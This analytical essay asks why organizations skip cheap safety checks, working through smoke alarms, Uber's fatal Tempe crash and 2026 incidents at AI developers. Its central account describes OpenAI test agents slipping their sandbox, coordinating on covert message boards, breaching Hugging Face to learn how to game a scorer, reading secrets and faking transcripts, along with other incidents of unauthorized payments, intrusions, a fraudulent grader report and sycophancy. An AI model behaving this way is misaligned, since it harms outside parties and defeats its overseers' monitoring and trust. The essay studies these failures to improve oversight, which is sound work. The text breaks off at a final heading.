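# Why capable organizations neglect cheap safety checks until a public incident

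## What counts as a cheap check, and why skipping one is a puzzle

Organizations that work with hazardous technology rely on tests, monitors and reviews to catch failures before they do harm. An organization may skip an expensive check because it lacks the money, but well-funded organizations with able staff also skip some inexpensive ones. They then suffer a serious failure that a skipped check would probably have caught, and adopt the check soon after the failure becomes public. In a recent case, in July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), monitoring that the company has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day earlier.

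### Checks, organizations and incidents

A cheap check is a test, monitor or review that takes little money or time to run compared with the loss it could prevent. One example is the test button on a smoke alarm. Pressing it takes a few seconds, and fire-safety bodies recommend doing so once a month. Firehouse's *Latest U.S. Smoke Alarm Data Reinforces Critical Importance of Fire Prevention Week* (2024) reports that working alarms cut the risk of dying in a home fire by 60%, and that 99% of American households say they have at least one alarm. Yet 61% test their alarms less than monthly and 33% never do. In 16% of households, the occupants believed every alarm worked, but a test found at least one fault.

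Forgetfulness may explain why a household skips a check, but it is a weaker explanation for a capable organization, meaning one with the money, staff and technical knowledge to run the check if it decides to. For example, if a large hospital with its own maintenance department leaves its fire alarms untested for a year, a shortage of electricians doesn't explain it.

A public incident is a failure that becomes known outside the organization, whether or not it caused great harm. A restaurant fire that brings out the fire brigade and gets into the local paper is a public incident, even if it ruins only a stove. A pan fire that the cook smothers with a lid is a near miss, because it could have caused serious harm but did not. Outsiders will probably never hear of it. *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires* (Ahrens, 2019) cites a US government survey covering 2004–2005, which found that households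 dealt with 97% of their fires without the fire department. Anyone who studies failures from public records therefore sees only a small and unrepresentative share of them.

### Four failures that look alike afterwards

After an accident, people often say "there was no check". The phrase can describe four situations, and smoke alarms illustrate each.

Sometimes nobody set up the check. Homes with no smoke alarm accounted for 26% of reported US home fires in 2012–2016 and 40% of the deaths, according to Ahrens.

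A coverage gap occurs when a check exists but does not run everywhere it should. In the survey of fires that households mostly handled themselves, when an alarm stayed silent, it was usually because the smoke never reached it. Alarms sounded in 37% of fires in homes with an alarm on every floor, but in only 4% of fires in homes where some floors had none.

A check can also raise an alert that nobody acts on. In 11–12% of home fires in England between 2013 and 2018, an alarm went off but wasn't what alerted people. In about 60% of those cases this was harmless because someone had already noticed the fire. In about a fifth, nobody was close enough to hear the alarm, which is again a coverage gap. In 13%, the occupants failed to respond.

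Finally, someone may have switched the check off. Among US alarms that should have sounded in a fire and did not, 43% had a missing or disconnected battery. Another 25% had a dead battery, which suggests neglect more than a decision. People often disable alarms because of unwanted alerts, mainly from cooking. Ahrens adds that even people who care about fire safety may silence an alarm that starts chirping in the middle of the night.

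Each of these may need its own explanation. A missing check may mean that nobody imagined the hazard or that nobody was responsible for it. To explain a coverage gap, it helps to know who set the boundary and what they assumed about the area outside it. To explain an ignored alert, it helps to know what the person on duty believed and had the authority to do. People usually disable a check because it gets in somebody's way. The remedies also differ, and fixing one failure can leave room for another. When Dallas firefighters returned to homes where their department had installed long-life alarms, 84% of the alarms were working in the group they visited after two years and 22% in the group they visited after ten.

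An organization can have several of these failures at once. On March 18, 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a self-driving test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a pedestrian. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, attributed the probable cause to the human operator, who was looking at her phone instead of the road. The group employed more than 1,000 people, but according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), it had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose sole job was to assess the risk of testing on public roads.

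Other checks existed and went largely unused. Each car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors seldom reviewed the footage, and usually only after someone had reported a possible infraction. Even so, they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phone use over eleven months. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed footage of the operator in the Tempe crash, whose phone was streaming a television show during the trip.

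Uber had also removed two safeguards, one for technical reasons and the other for operational ones. The car, a Volvo, came from the factory with automatic emergency braking, which shut down whenever Uber's own driving system took over. Both companies regarded the two systems as incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no way to rank competing commands. The other safeguard was a second person in the car. Uber dropped that position in the autumn of 2017, after a new tablet had simplified the work, and the change let the company put more test cars on the road. It would be a mistake to attribute both decisions to carelessness.

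Uber halted its road tests the day after the crash. When it resumed them nine months later, it left Volvo's braking on alongside its own system, put a second operator back in the car, and monitored operators' attention in real time. The conflict between the two systems had been a real obstacle, but engineers could resolve it in less than a year.

### The decision rule

Courts have long had to decide when a precaution is worth its cost. In January 1944 a tug's crew was rearranging barges in New York Harbor when the *Anna C* broke adrift, struck a tanker whose propeller tore a hole in her, and sank with a cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but her attendant, the bargee, had left the previous evening, so nobody was aboard to notice the leak. Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability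 of the accident (P), the gravity of the injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B), and that the owner is liable if B < P × L. Keeping the bargee aboard would have been a cheap check, since the barge's hire already included an attendant. The court left the barge's owner to bear a third of the damage from the sinking. Hand also wrote that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison", and the ruling required someone aboard only during the working hours of daylight.

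Hand's formula takes for granted that the precaution works. Most checks catch only some failures, so a practical version needs one more term. A check is worth running if

c < p × q × L

where c is its yearly cost, p the yearly chance of the failure, q the chance that the check stops it, and L the loss. Without the check, the expected yearly loss is p × L. With it, the expected loss falls to p × (1 − q) × L, and the organization pays c. The saving is p × q × L, and the check pays for itself when the saving exceeds c.

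Suppose a monitor costs $2 million a year, the failure it guards against has a 2% chance of happening each year, the monitor would stop it half the time, and the loss would be $1 billion. The expected yearly loss is $20 million without the monitor and $10 million with it, so the organization spends $2 million to avoid $10 million in expected losses. The monitor would still cover its cost if any one of the three estimates were five times too high, meaning that the yearly chance was 0.4%, the monitor stopped only one failure in ten, or the loss was $200 million.

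A q of one half is plausible. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements in the Tempe crash, and its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them, or 85%. In the other three, it cut the speed at impact to under 10 mph, compared with 39 mph in the real crash. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and covered a single known accident, so 85% is too high an estimate for accidents in general. US home fires killed 5.7 people per 1,000 fires where an alarm operated, 54% lower than the 12.3 per 1,000 where none did. Some of that gap may exist because households that keep their alarms working are also more careful in other ways.

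The probability of failure, p, is the hardest term to estimate. Before the crash, Uber's test fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. The NTSB counted 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. A manager reading that record could not have told whether the yearly chance of killing a pedestrian was 2% or 0.2%. In the worked example, the benefit at 0.2% falls to $1 million, and the monitor is no longer worth its cost. Experience doesn't settle the question quickly either, because even at 2% a year, an organization that skips the check has about an 82% chance of getting through ten years without the failure.

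Still, on the numbers given, skipping the check looks irrational because it gives up an expected $8 million a year. This is puzzling because a capable organization can do that calculation. One possible explanation is that the organization's own costs and benefits are different. The true cost of the check includes staff time spent on false alarms, and the firm may bear only part of the loss from an accident. Another is that the check that would have mattered stands out only in hindsight. Before the accident, it was one of perhaps a hundred candidates, and running them all at $2 million each would cost $200 million a year.

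The hindsight objection is a good one when nobody had built the check. It is much weaker for a coverage gap or a disabled safeguard, because the organization had already chosen that check over the others and paid for it. Uber, for example, had already installed cameras to watch its operators, so it did not need hindsight to think of that check.

Three bodies of research are relevant to this puzzle. Accident studies reconstruct, often from investigators' files, how ordinary decisions inside an organization led to a disaster. Breach research examines break-ins to computer systems, including which basic protections were missing and how the victims found out. Research on safety culture examines the shared habits and priorities that shape how an organization treats risks and warnings. For example, the NTSB traced Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of operators to an inadequate safety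 culture.

### Agents, evaluations, sandboxes and monitors

For AI developers, the check is often a monitor that watches what a model does during testing. An AI agent is a system in which an AI model not only produces text but also takes actions, such as running commands, browsing websites or editing files, over many steps to complete a task. An internal evaluation is a test that a developer runs on its own model, often before release, to learn what the model can do. Some evaluations deliberately measure dangerous abilities. For example, OpenAI uses ExploitGym to test whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. The company runs this test without the filters that block such work in its products, to see the model's full ability.

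The test therefore runs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. OpenAI describes its sandboxes as virtual computers in the cloud that carry out a model's actions, such as editing a slide presentation, while restricting what code can run and whether it can affect the outside world. The isolation is seldom total, because many tasks require the agent to install software from outside the sandbox.

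Chain-of-thought monitoring checks the reasoning that many current models write out in ordinary language before they act or answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) defines a monitor as an automated system that reads this reasoning, along with other relevant information, and flags anything suspicious. The developer can then block the action, substitute a safer one or have someone take a closer look. The monitor is often just another language model, less capable than the one it watches, with instructions on what to look for.

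The method works for two reasons. On hard tasks, a model of the usual design has to use the written text as working memory, because it can't carry out a series of reasoning steps beyond a certain length inside the network alone. Models also tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. Before cheating on a task or sabotaging it, models have written phrases as plain as "Let's hack". A monitor that raises many false alarms can still be useful when it is easy to have the model try again.

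Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, recommended investing in such monitoring in July 2025, a year before the Hugging Face break-in. They warned that harmful reasoning can stay hidden behind text that looks innocent, and that some harmful acts need hardly any reasoning. If developers train a model by rewarding reasoning that looks acceptable, the text may also become a less faithful record of how the model reaches its decisions. In the decision rule, q is therefore below one and may fall from one model to the next, so Korbak and colleagues want developers to keep measuring it.

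## How OpenAI's monitoring missed its agents' attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was already using chain-of-thought monitoring in July 2026, but not on the evaluations that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. That gap explains only part of the failure. At least three times in the six weeks before the attack, OpenAI staff saw signs that agents were getting around their restrictions, but each time the tests continued or soon resumed.

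### Six weeks of warnings

OpenAI didn't want its agents downloading software straight from the internet, so it ran its own copy of Artifactory, a service that stores software packages, and gave the agents a shared login. On May 12, during a training run, an agent that couldn't reach a file it needed left a note in Artifactory asking any other agent with the file to upload it. By the next day, other agents had found notes like this one and were adding their own. OpenAI, which had meant the agents to work in isolation, later called this a message board.

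By May 26, agents were also reaching the internet from runs where OpenAI had not allowed it. Around the same time, about two weeks after the first note, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found instances of disallowed internet access. On August 10, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's staff "didn't notice for weeks". OpenAI disclosed the team's late-May sighting in its technical report 16 days later, but did not name the team or say whom it told.

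On June 26, agents gained administrator control of Artifactory. The next day, a cybersecurity monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, in which a program probes many machines for one that will accept a connection. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation, the hacking test described earlier. They found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

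Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts this among several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. The responders had found agents talking to each other, which nothing in ExploitGym called for. OpenAI has not published the responders' reasoning, but suspicious traffic may have looked normal to them because the test asks agents to hack.

The run went on for another week. Late on July 4, the agents' activity overwhelmed Artifactory and caused an outage. Responders returned after an alert on July 5 and this time found signs of the administrator-level break-in. They took Artifactory offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the vulnerable routes they knew of and rebuilt the service. They also reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7.

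These repairs addressed the server but not the agents' behavior. The rebuild wiped the message board only as a side effect. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the July 5 response did not know about the board or what the agents' communication meant. But at least two groups of employees had already seen the board: the team that watched an agent use it in late May, and the responders who investigated the June 27 alert.

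### The attack and its discovery

Agents regained access to the internet just after midnight UTC on July 8 and had a new message board later that day. The best account of what followed is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one at the AI safety group Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI, on terms the company set, and found that it had launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 of them used the main message board between July 8 and July 13, sending each other over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. An unreleased research model powered about 95% of the agents involved, and the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest.

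Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks, but their messages show that they expected the scoring program to check how they got the answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how agents got their answers, so the attack didn't raise their scores.

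The intrusion began on Saturday, July 11. Agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories before Hugging Face shut them out on July 13. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which Hugging Face published on July 16, described an attack by an autonomous AI agent system that seemed to be built on a framework for security research. Hugging Face did not know which model the system used.

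OpenAI apparently didn't recognize the description. It contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether the breach had affected its own data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

On July 19, at 12:03 UTC, OpenAI's cybersecurity tool flagged unusual account activity in Artifactory. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved and contacted Hugging Face about them. OpenAI realized only then that its evaluation was connected to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). It told the public on July 21.

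According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, OpenAI's first announcement credited the company's security team with discovering the anomalous activity. That is accurate but generous, because the team discovered a separate attack on July 19, which targeted OpenAI's own systems and had played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion. If the agents had left OpenAI's network alone after July 13, the team might never have received that alert. OpenAI would then probably have learned of the intrusion from Hugging Face, whose investigators had already come across the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

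The alerts of June 27, July 5 and July 19 all fell on weekends, the second during the Independence Day holiday. OpenAI has not said whether staffing played a part. Hugging Face, which was also attacked over a weekend, has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

### Which checks were running, and where

The cybersecurity tool that raised the alerts of June 27 and July 19 monitored machines, accounts and network traffic. Such a tool can detect odd activity on a server, but it provides little evidence of what an agent is trying to do. OpenAI has been setting up a common baseline of such monitoring across its research systems since the attack, which suggests that the tool's coverage of them was patchy.

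Chain-of-thought monitoring could have supplied the missing information about the agents' aims. Before the incident, OpenAI ran it on many of its main training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents. The technical report describes narrower monitoring, focused on internal coding and not on research workloads. Training runs are research workloads, so the two accounts don't quite agree, and neither makes clear whether the runs in which the first message board appeared were monitored. In both accounts, the monitoring did not cover the ExploitGym evaluations. OpenAI was also working on ways to monitor agents over long tasks, and Scientific American mentions a separate OpenAI post about monitoring that evaluates an agent's full sequence of actions.

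OpenAI already had the data it needed for the check, as Uber did with its driver-facing cameras. OpenAI had stored the agents' transcripts, including their reasoning, and later gave about 1,300 of them to the outside investigators. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that analyzing agents' logs "sounds like 101 of agent monitoring" and that he was not sure why leading AI developers don't do it.

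Delangue was speaking as the victim, and what he said has a partial answer. Four people familiar with OpenAI's testing told Reuters that the company often runs several evaluations at once, each producing data so quickly that employees struggle to follow them all in real time. That is a good reason not to rely on people reading logs, but it doesn't justify going without an automated monitor. Hugging Face used AI to work through more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack in hours, a job that would usually have taken days.

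OpenAI left off the filters that block hacking requests, along with two other safeguards that it uses in its products. One is a set of standing instructions that t
 its coding agents to stay within bounds. The other is a mode called auto-review, in which a second model examines risky actions before the agent can carry them out.

OpenAI had a sound reason to turn off the filters, but a weaker one for going without its normal instructions and auto-review. After the incident, it found that agents taking the same test could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when given ChatGPT's normal setup and instructions. In preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tried it on. Instructions and action reviews could conceivably lower an agent's score, which would defeat the purpose of testing its full ability. A monitor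 that only watches the agent and alerts a person would not lower the score.

An alarm that counted new entries in Artifactory might also have worked, and it would not have needed to interpret any agent's reasoning. The part of Artifactory that served as the main message board held about 20 million files and folders when OpenAI copied it on July 20. About 1.2 million of these were messages or fragments of files that agents were sending each other, and Wijk and colleagues' initial inspection suggested that under 5% of the rest came from ordinary use. The agents had already crashed the service once by overloading it.

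### How far to trust OpenAI's estimate

OpenAI estimates that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach, which is plausible given the timing. Agents were back on the internet more than three days before they first extracted data from a Hugging Face server, early on July 11. They also made little effort to hide their thinking. When one agent found the message board, it wrote "We've found other agents!" Another noted that it was attacking an outside company with a leaked credential and that this was "arguably unauthorized".

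Still, this is the company's own estimate, made afterwards, and no outsider has confirmed it. Wijk and colleagues' investigation did not cover how effective the safeguards were, and they did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate with the estimate, so readers can't tell how many harmless runs the same monitor would have flagged that week.

The estimate also concerns the system as OpenAI expanded it after the attack. When the company reviewed old transcripts, it used what it had learned from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behavior, so they ought to do well on that incident. To judge whether OpenAI neglected a cheap check, one would want to know how the monitors it already had in early July would have performed if someone had extended them to ExploitGym. OpenAI has not published that figure. Given how openly the agents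 wrote, my guess is that even the older monitors had a fair chance of catching them.

Some agents also tampered with the record. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined, in which an agent made it look as though it had run one command when it had run another. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors ultimately receive. These findings are hard to reconcile unless the monitors use a different record from the one the investigators received. The tampering may not have mattered much in this case, because the fakes were small tests, the steps for setting them up stayed visible in the transcripts, and the agents showed no sign of trying to doctor their reasoning.

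Future models' reasoning may be harder to read. Greenblatt points out that the agents in this attack reasoned and communicated in natural language, which later agents might not do. Fortune (2026) cites this point in a September article that questions chain-of-thought monitoring as a defense.

Even a perfect monitor only raises an alert, and someone then has to act on it. In the decision rule from the previous section, q is the chance that a check stops the failure. For a monitor, it can be split in two:

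q = d × a

where d is the chance that the monitor raises an alert in time and a is the chance that someone then stops the activity. Take the earlier example, in which a company faces an expected loss of $20 million a year. Suppose its monitor catches 90% of dangerous activity, but responders stop only a third of what it catches. Then q is 0.3, and the monitor prevents $6 million in expected losses. Making the monitor perfect would add less than $1 million to that. Getting responders to act every time would add $12 million.

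These numbers are invented, but OpenAI's position before the attack resembled the example. Its new rules address a as well as d. For the most severe alerts, responders are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The June 27 alert was real, so under this rule responders would have been expected to pause the run, provided that somebody had classed the alert as severe.

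### Sorting the missed chances

OpenAI's record includes all four kinds of failure from the previous section.

| Date (2026) | Missed chance | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| From May 12 | Agents exchange notes during training | Coverage gap, if no monitor was reading those runs |
| Late May | A team sees the message board and disallowed internet access | Alert not acted on |
| June 27 | Responders find the message board and let the run continue | Alert not acted on |
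| July 5–7 | Responders repair Artifactory, and evaluations restart | Alert acted on only in part |
| July 8–13 | No monitor reads the reasoning of agents in ExploitGym | Coverage gap |
| July 8–13 | Filters against hacking requests are off during the test | Check switched off, for a stated reason |
| July 16–19 | OpenAI does not connect Hugging Face's description with its own agents | Probably no check in place |

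The last row is the least certain. An AI developer running thousands of hacking agents could have a rule to search its own logs whenever another company reports an attack by an unidentified AI. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it had such a rule, and in that account the search started with the July 19 alert.

OpenAI staff spotted the activity in late May and on June 27, and on July 5 they found the damage it had done. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, cite all three dates as missed chances to spot it. More monitoring would have given staff more to look at, but the late-May team still would not have known whom to inform, and the on-call staff on June 27 still would have had no rule for when to stop a run. OpenAI comes close to conceding this. It writes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered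 an earlier response", and in the summary it published the same day, it uses "should" instead of "could".

Stopping the run on June 27 would not necessarily have prevented the attack. In its July 5 response, OpenAI did halt the tests, close the routes it had found and erase the message board, but agents were back on the internet about three hours after the earliest of the new runs that Wijk and colleagues examined. The research model had also gone through training while the first board existed, and OpenAI thinks that training reinforced the habit of using such channels. A pause would have helped only if OpenAI had used it to investigate why agents kept looking for ways out, and had kept the tests off until it had an answer. The late-May sighting was the best clue, but the leaders in charge on July 5 didn't have it.

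In July, Reuters reported that earlier tests of OpenAI's models had produced cases in which monitoring systems were disconnected. If true, this would add another switched-off check to the table, but the claim rests on one anonymous person, and Reuters could not establish any link to the July attack. CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face* gives the fullest version of the story, and Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* quotes the original sentences. The wording leaves open whether employees disconnected the monitoring, which would make this a familiar case of a disabled safeguard, or agents did, which would make it a security breach.

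An OpenAI spokeswoman said the Reuters story contained "several inaccuracies" but would not say what they were. The story also cited three people who said an agent had left notes explaining how to escape OpenAI's constraints, and OpenAI's later account of the message board broadly supports this. That makes the Reuters sources somewhat more credible, but it doesn't confirm the claim about disconnected monitoring, which OpenAI's technical report does not mention.

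## How common missing checks are across AI developers

Other AI developers have missed checks like the one OpenAI left off ExploitGym, but nobody outside the companies can say how often. Published ratings mostly measure what each company discloses. Known incidents are better evidence of what companies do, but most come from OpenAI, which has searched its old logs and published some of what it found. A rival with fewer known incidents may be more careful or may not have searched its own logs.

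### What the ratings measure

The broadest recent rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine developers up to June 3, 2026, and sorted it into 37 indicators across six domains. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the domains they knew best, using absolute standards instead of ranking them against each other. The institute averaged the results. Three of its six domains bear most directly on missing checks:

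| Developer | Overall | Risk assessment | Existential safety | Information sharing | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | D+ | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | D | B- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | F | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | F | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | F | D | No |
| xAI | F | D- | F | D | No |
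| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | F | F | F | D- | No |

One indicator, close to the check that OpenAI was missing, covers whether a company has technical controls to detect and prevent misalignment (behavior its developers did not intend) when it uses its own models internally. It belongs to the existential safety domain, which six of the nine companies failed. But the experts graded each domain as a whole, and this one also covers long-term strategy and research, so a company that got an F may still have monitoring.

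The institute ranked OpenAI first in risk assessment, citing its broad set of tests and its work with outside testers. The experts received their evidence five weeks before agents got out of one of those tests. The risk assessment indicators cover which dangerous abilities a company tests for, how it draws them out of the model, and whether outsiders take part. None covers whether anybody watches the model during the test, so a company could earn the top grade for a dangerous test that nobody monitored. The institute did advise OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before using a model widely inside the company.

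A company's grades also depend on how much it tells outsiders. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it has trouble distinguishing poor transparency from poor practice. It relies mainly on public documents and a 35-question survey, and it has to assume that official statements are true. The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. xAI had answered every previous survey but not this one, and it fell from fourth place to seventh.

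Careful companies may be more willing to answer the survey. Z.ai answered and finished only 0.01 of a grade point ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did not respond. Still, the scoring method accounts for some of the penalty for not answering, because answering the survey is one of the ten indicators for information sharing.

Nondisclosure can lower scores even more in a narrower assessment. Between 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, and researchers later scored them on their public disclosures about keeping those commitments. One commitment was to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The average score on it was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero, including Apple, Nvidia and Meta. A zero probably means that the company had published nothing the researchers could credit, since it is hard to believe that Apple and Nvidia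 do nothing to protect valuable files. Meta, for instance, scored at least 60% overall across the eight commitments. The Future of Life Institute did not try to grade spending on the security of model weights, because companies rarely disclose it.

Other assessments examine promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) applies 65 weighted criteria to twelve developers' policies for identifying and reducing catastrophic risks. These criteria help judge a policy, but a company can write a good one and then fail to follow it or withdraw it. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) says this voluntary system is eroding before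 governments have built a durable replacement.

Guidelight AI Standards assessed five US developers in August 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. It scored them from 0 to 5 on six practices, and none scored above 3. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* mentions an April assessment from UC Berkeley that covered four of the same companies and called for stronger documentation and controls. The raters broadly agree that the companies' practices fall short, but they rely on much of the same public material, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be.

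### Incidents that companies found months later

Early on June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending in Australia tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health statistics agency. It then broke into a Medicare statistics site run by another agency, Services Australia. The agent lacked the safeguards that OpenAI's public models normally have. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent retrieved both public and non-public files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed, according to *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026).

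Documents that the government tabled in parliament give unusually exact dates for the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates OpenAI's first internal record of the breach to August 12 or earlier, about eight weeks after it happened. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on September 10, 83 days after the break-in and at least 29 days after finding out about it.

The missing check was a live monitor on the agent's actions. Whether it would have been cheap depends on the scale. OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review spanning "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Monitoring a billion runs would cost $1 million at a tenth of a cent per run, or $100 million at ten cents per run. OpenAI has not published the actual cost, but the review shows that it could search records on that scale.

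Telling the victim sooner would have taken much less effort. OpenAI may have needed some of those four weeks to confirm what its agent had done, but a short preliminary warning would have let Services Australia start fixing the security flaw.

The agency's own check was also slow. OpenAI emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later, during what the agency calls a daily sweep. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after the email.

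Delays like this are common in OpenAI's list of incidents, which had reached 19 by mid-October. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most took place in May or June and that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. During a test on June 26, for example, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and made an unauthorized payment, which OpenAI discovered in September. The model had questioned in its written reasoning whether it had permission, then decided that the money was "effectively abandoned", so a monitor reading that text would have had ample reason to flag the payment.

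In another June incident, an agent bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Doubts about whether this was ethical appeared more than once in its reasoning. A second AI model was already grading the agent's work, but it did not consistently flag the behavior and marked some of the responses correct. If the grader could see how the agent had obtained the data, also asking it to judge the agent's conduct would have added little expense. OpenAI has since extended its misalignment monitoring to all of its evaluations and reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

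On October 6, one of OpenAI's automated graders tried to upload fraudulent reports about what it had found in an evaluation. The incident was on the public list within ten days, a much shorter delay than in the June incidents, though a single case can't establish a trend.

Outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective were the first to publicize that OpenAI's agents had been using DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers, as a message board. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade when the researchers found roughly 17,000 posts there and traced the activity to the agents. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) recounts how they reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. OpenAI acknowledged the episode the day after the researchers published. The company had kept quiet about it for weeks,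 according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*.

An alarm on the number of posts going to any one outside site would have taken little effort to build, and thousands of posts to a nearly dead wiki should have set it off. But an alarm only helps with detection, and OpenAI also failed to disclose what it knew. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* cites a statement in which the company said it had historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question" and reported it in research publications. On that view, a model misusing a stranger's website was a finding to write up later, and the company didn't have to warn the website's owner.

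Anthropic had a similar delay. In July 2026 its model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little damage, but Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it. Fortune reported in October that the police called that delay "unacceptable". That month the company described a wider set of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction when it should have stopped.

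A block on submitting forms to live websites would probably have prevented the false tip, and it is easy to set up. The bigger drawback is that cutting an agent off from the web makes tests less realistic, so the developer learns less about how the agent behaves there. Building convincing copies of websites takes work. A list of approved sites would be a reasonable compromise for many tests.

An AI agent at Meta apparently posted an unauthorized analysis of company and user data on an internal forum in March 2026. Harvey (2026), in *This Week in AI*, reports that this triggered a "Sev 1" security incident, a label for serious problems. Meta could have required a person to approve the agent's posts. Each approval would take a few seconds, but if the agent asked for permission hundreds of times a day, people would soon approve its requests without reading them.

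### Failures that users could see

People discovered two earlier failures much faster because they happened in public products. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas, a tendency known as sycophancy. Users noticed almost at once, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

OpenAI later explained that the tests it used to approve a release included none specifically for sycophancy. Adding one would have taken little work, since researchers had already published several and running one takes little computing time compared with training a model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had also warned that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company's other evaluations looked good, users in a trial seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI released it. The missing test mattered partly because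 it would have provided a number to weigh against the favorable results, where the testers had only an impression.

xAI's failure involved its chatbot Grok and the standing instructions that shape Grok's answers. In February 2025, users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said that an employee had added it without asking anyone. On May 14, someone changed the instructions again, and Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI called the change unauthorized and said that it had circumvented the company's review process.

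This was probably the easiest missing check to add. Software teams routinely configure their systems to block a change until a second person approves it. xAI had a review process by May, but an employee could still get around it three months after the first incident exposed the same weakness.

The public found the problems in both companies' products within hours or days. The false police tip and many of OpenAI's June incidents took two months or more to surface, because hardly anyone outside the company could see them. Internal tests may therefore need automated monitoring more than products do, even though the products serve paying customers.

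### Companies that look harder find more

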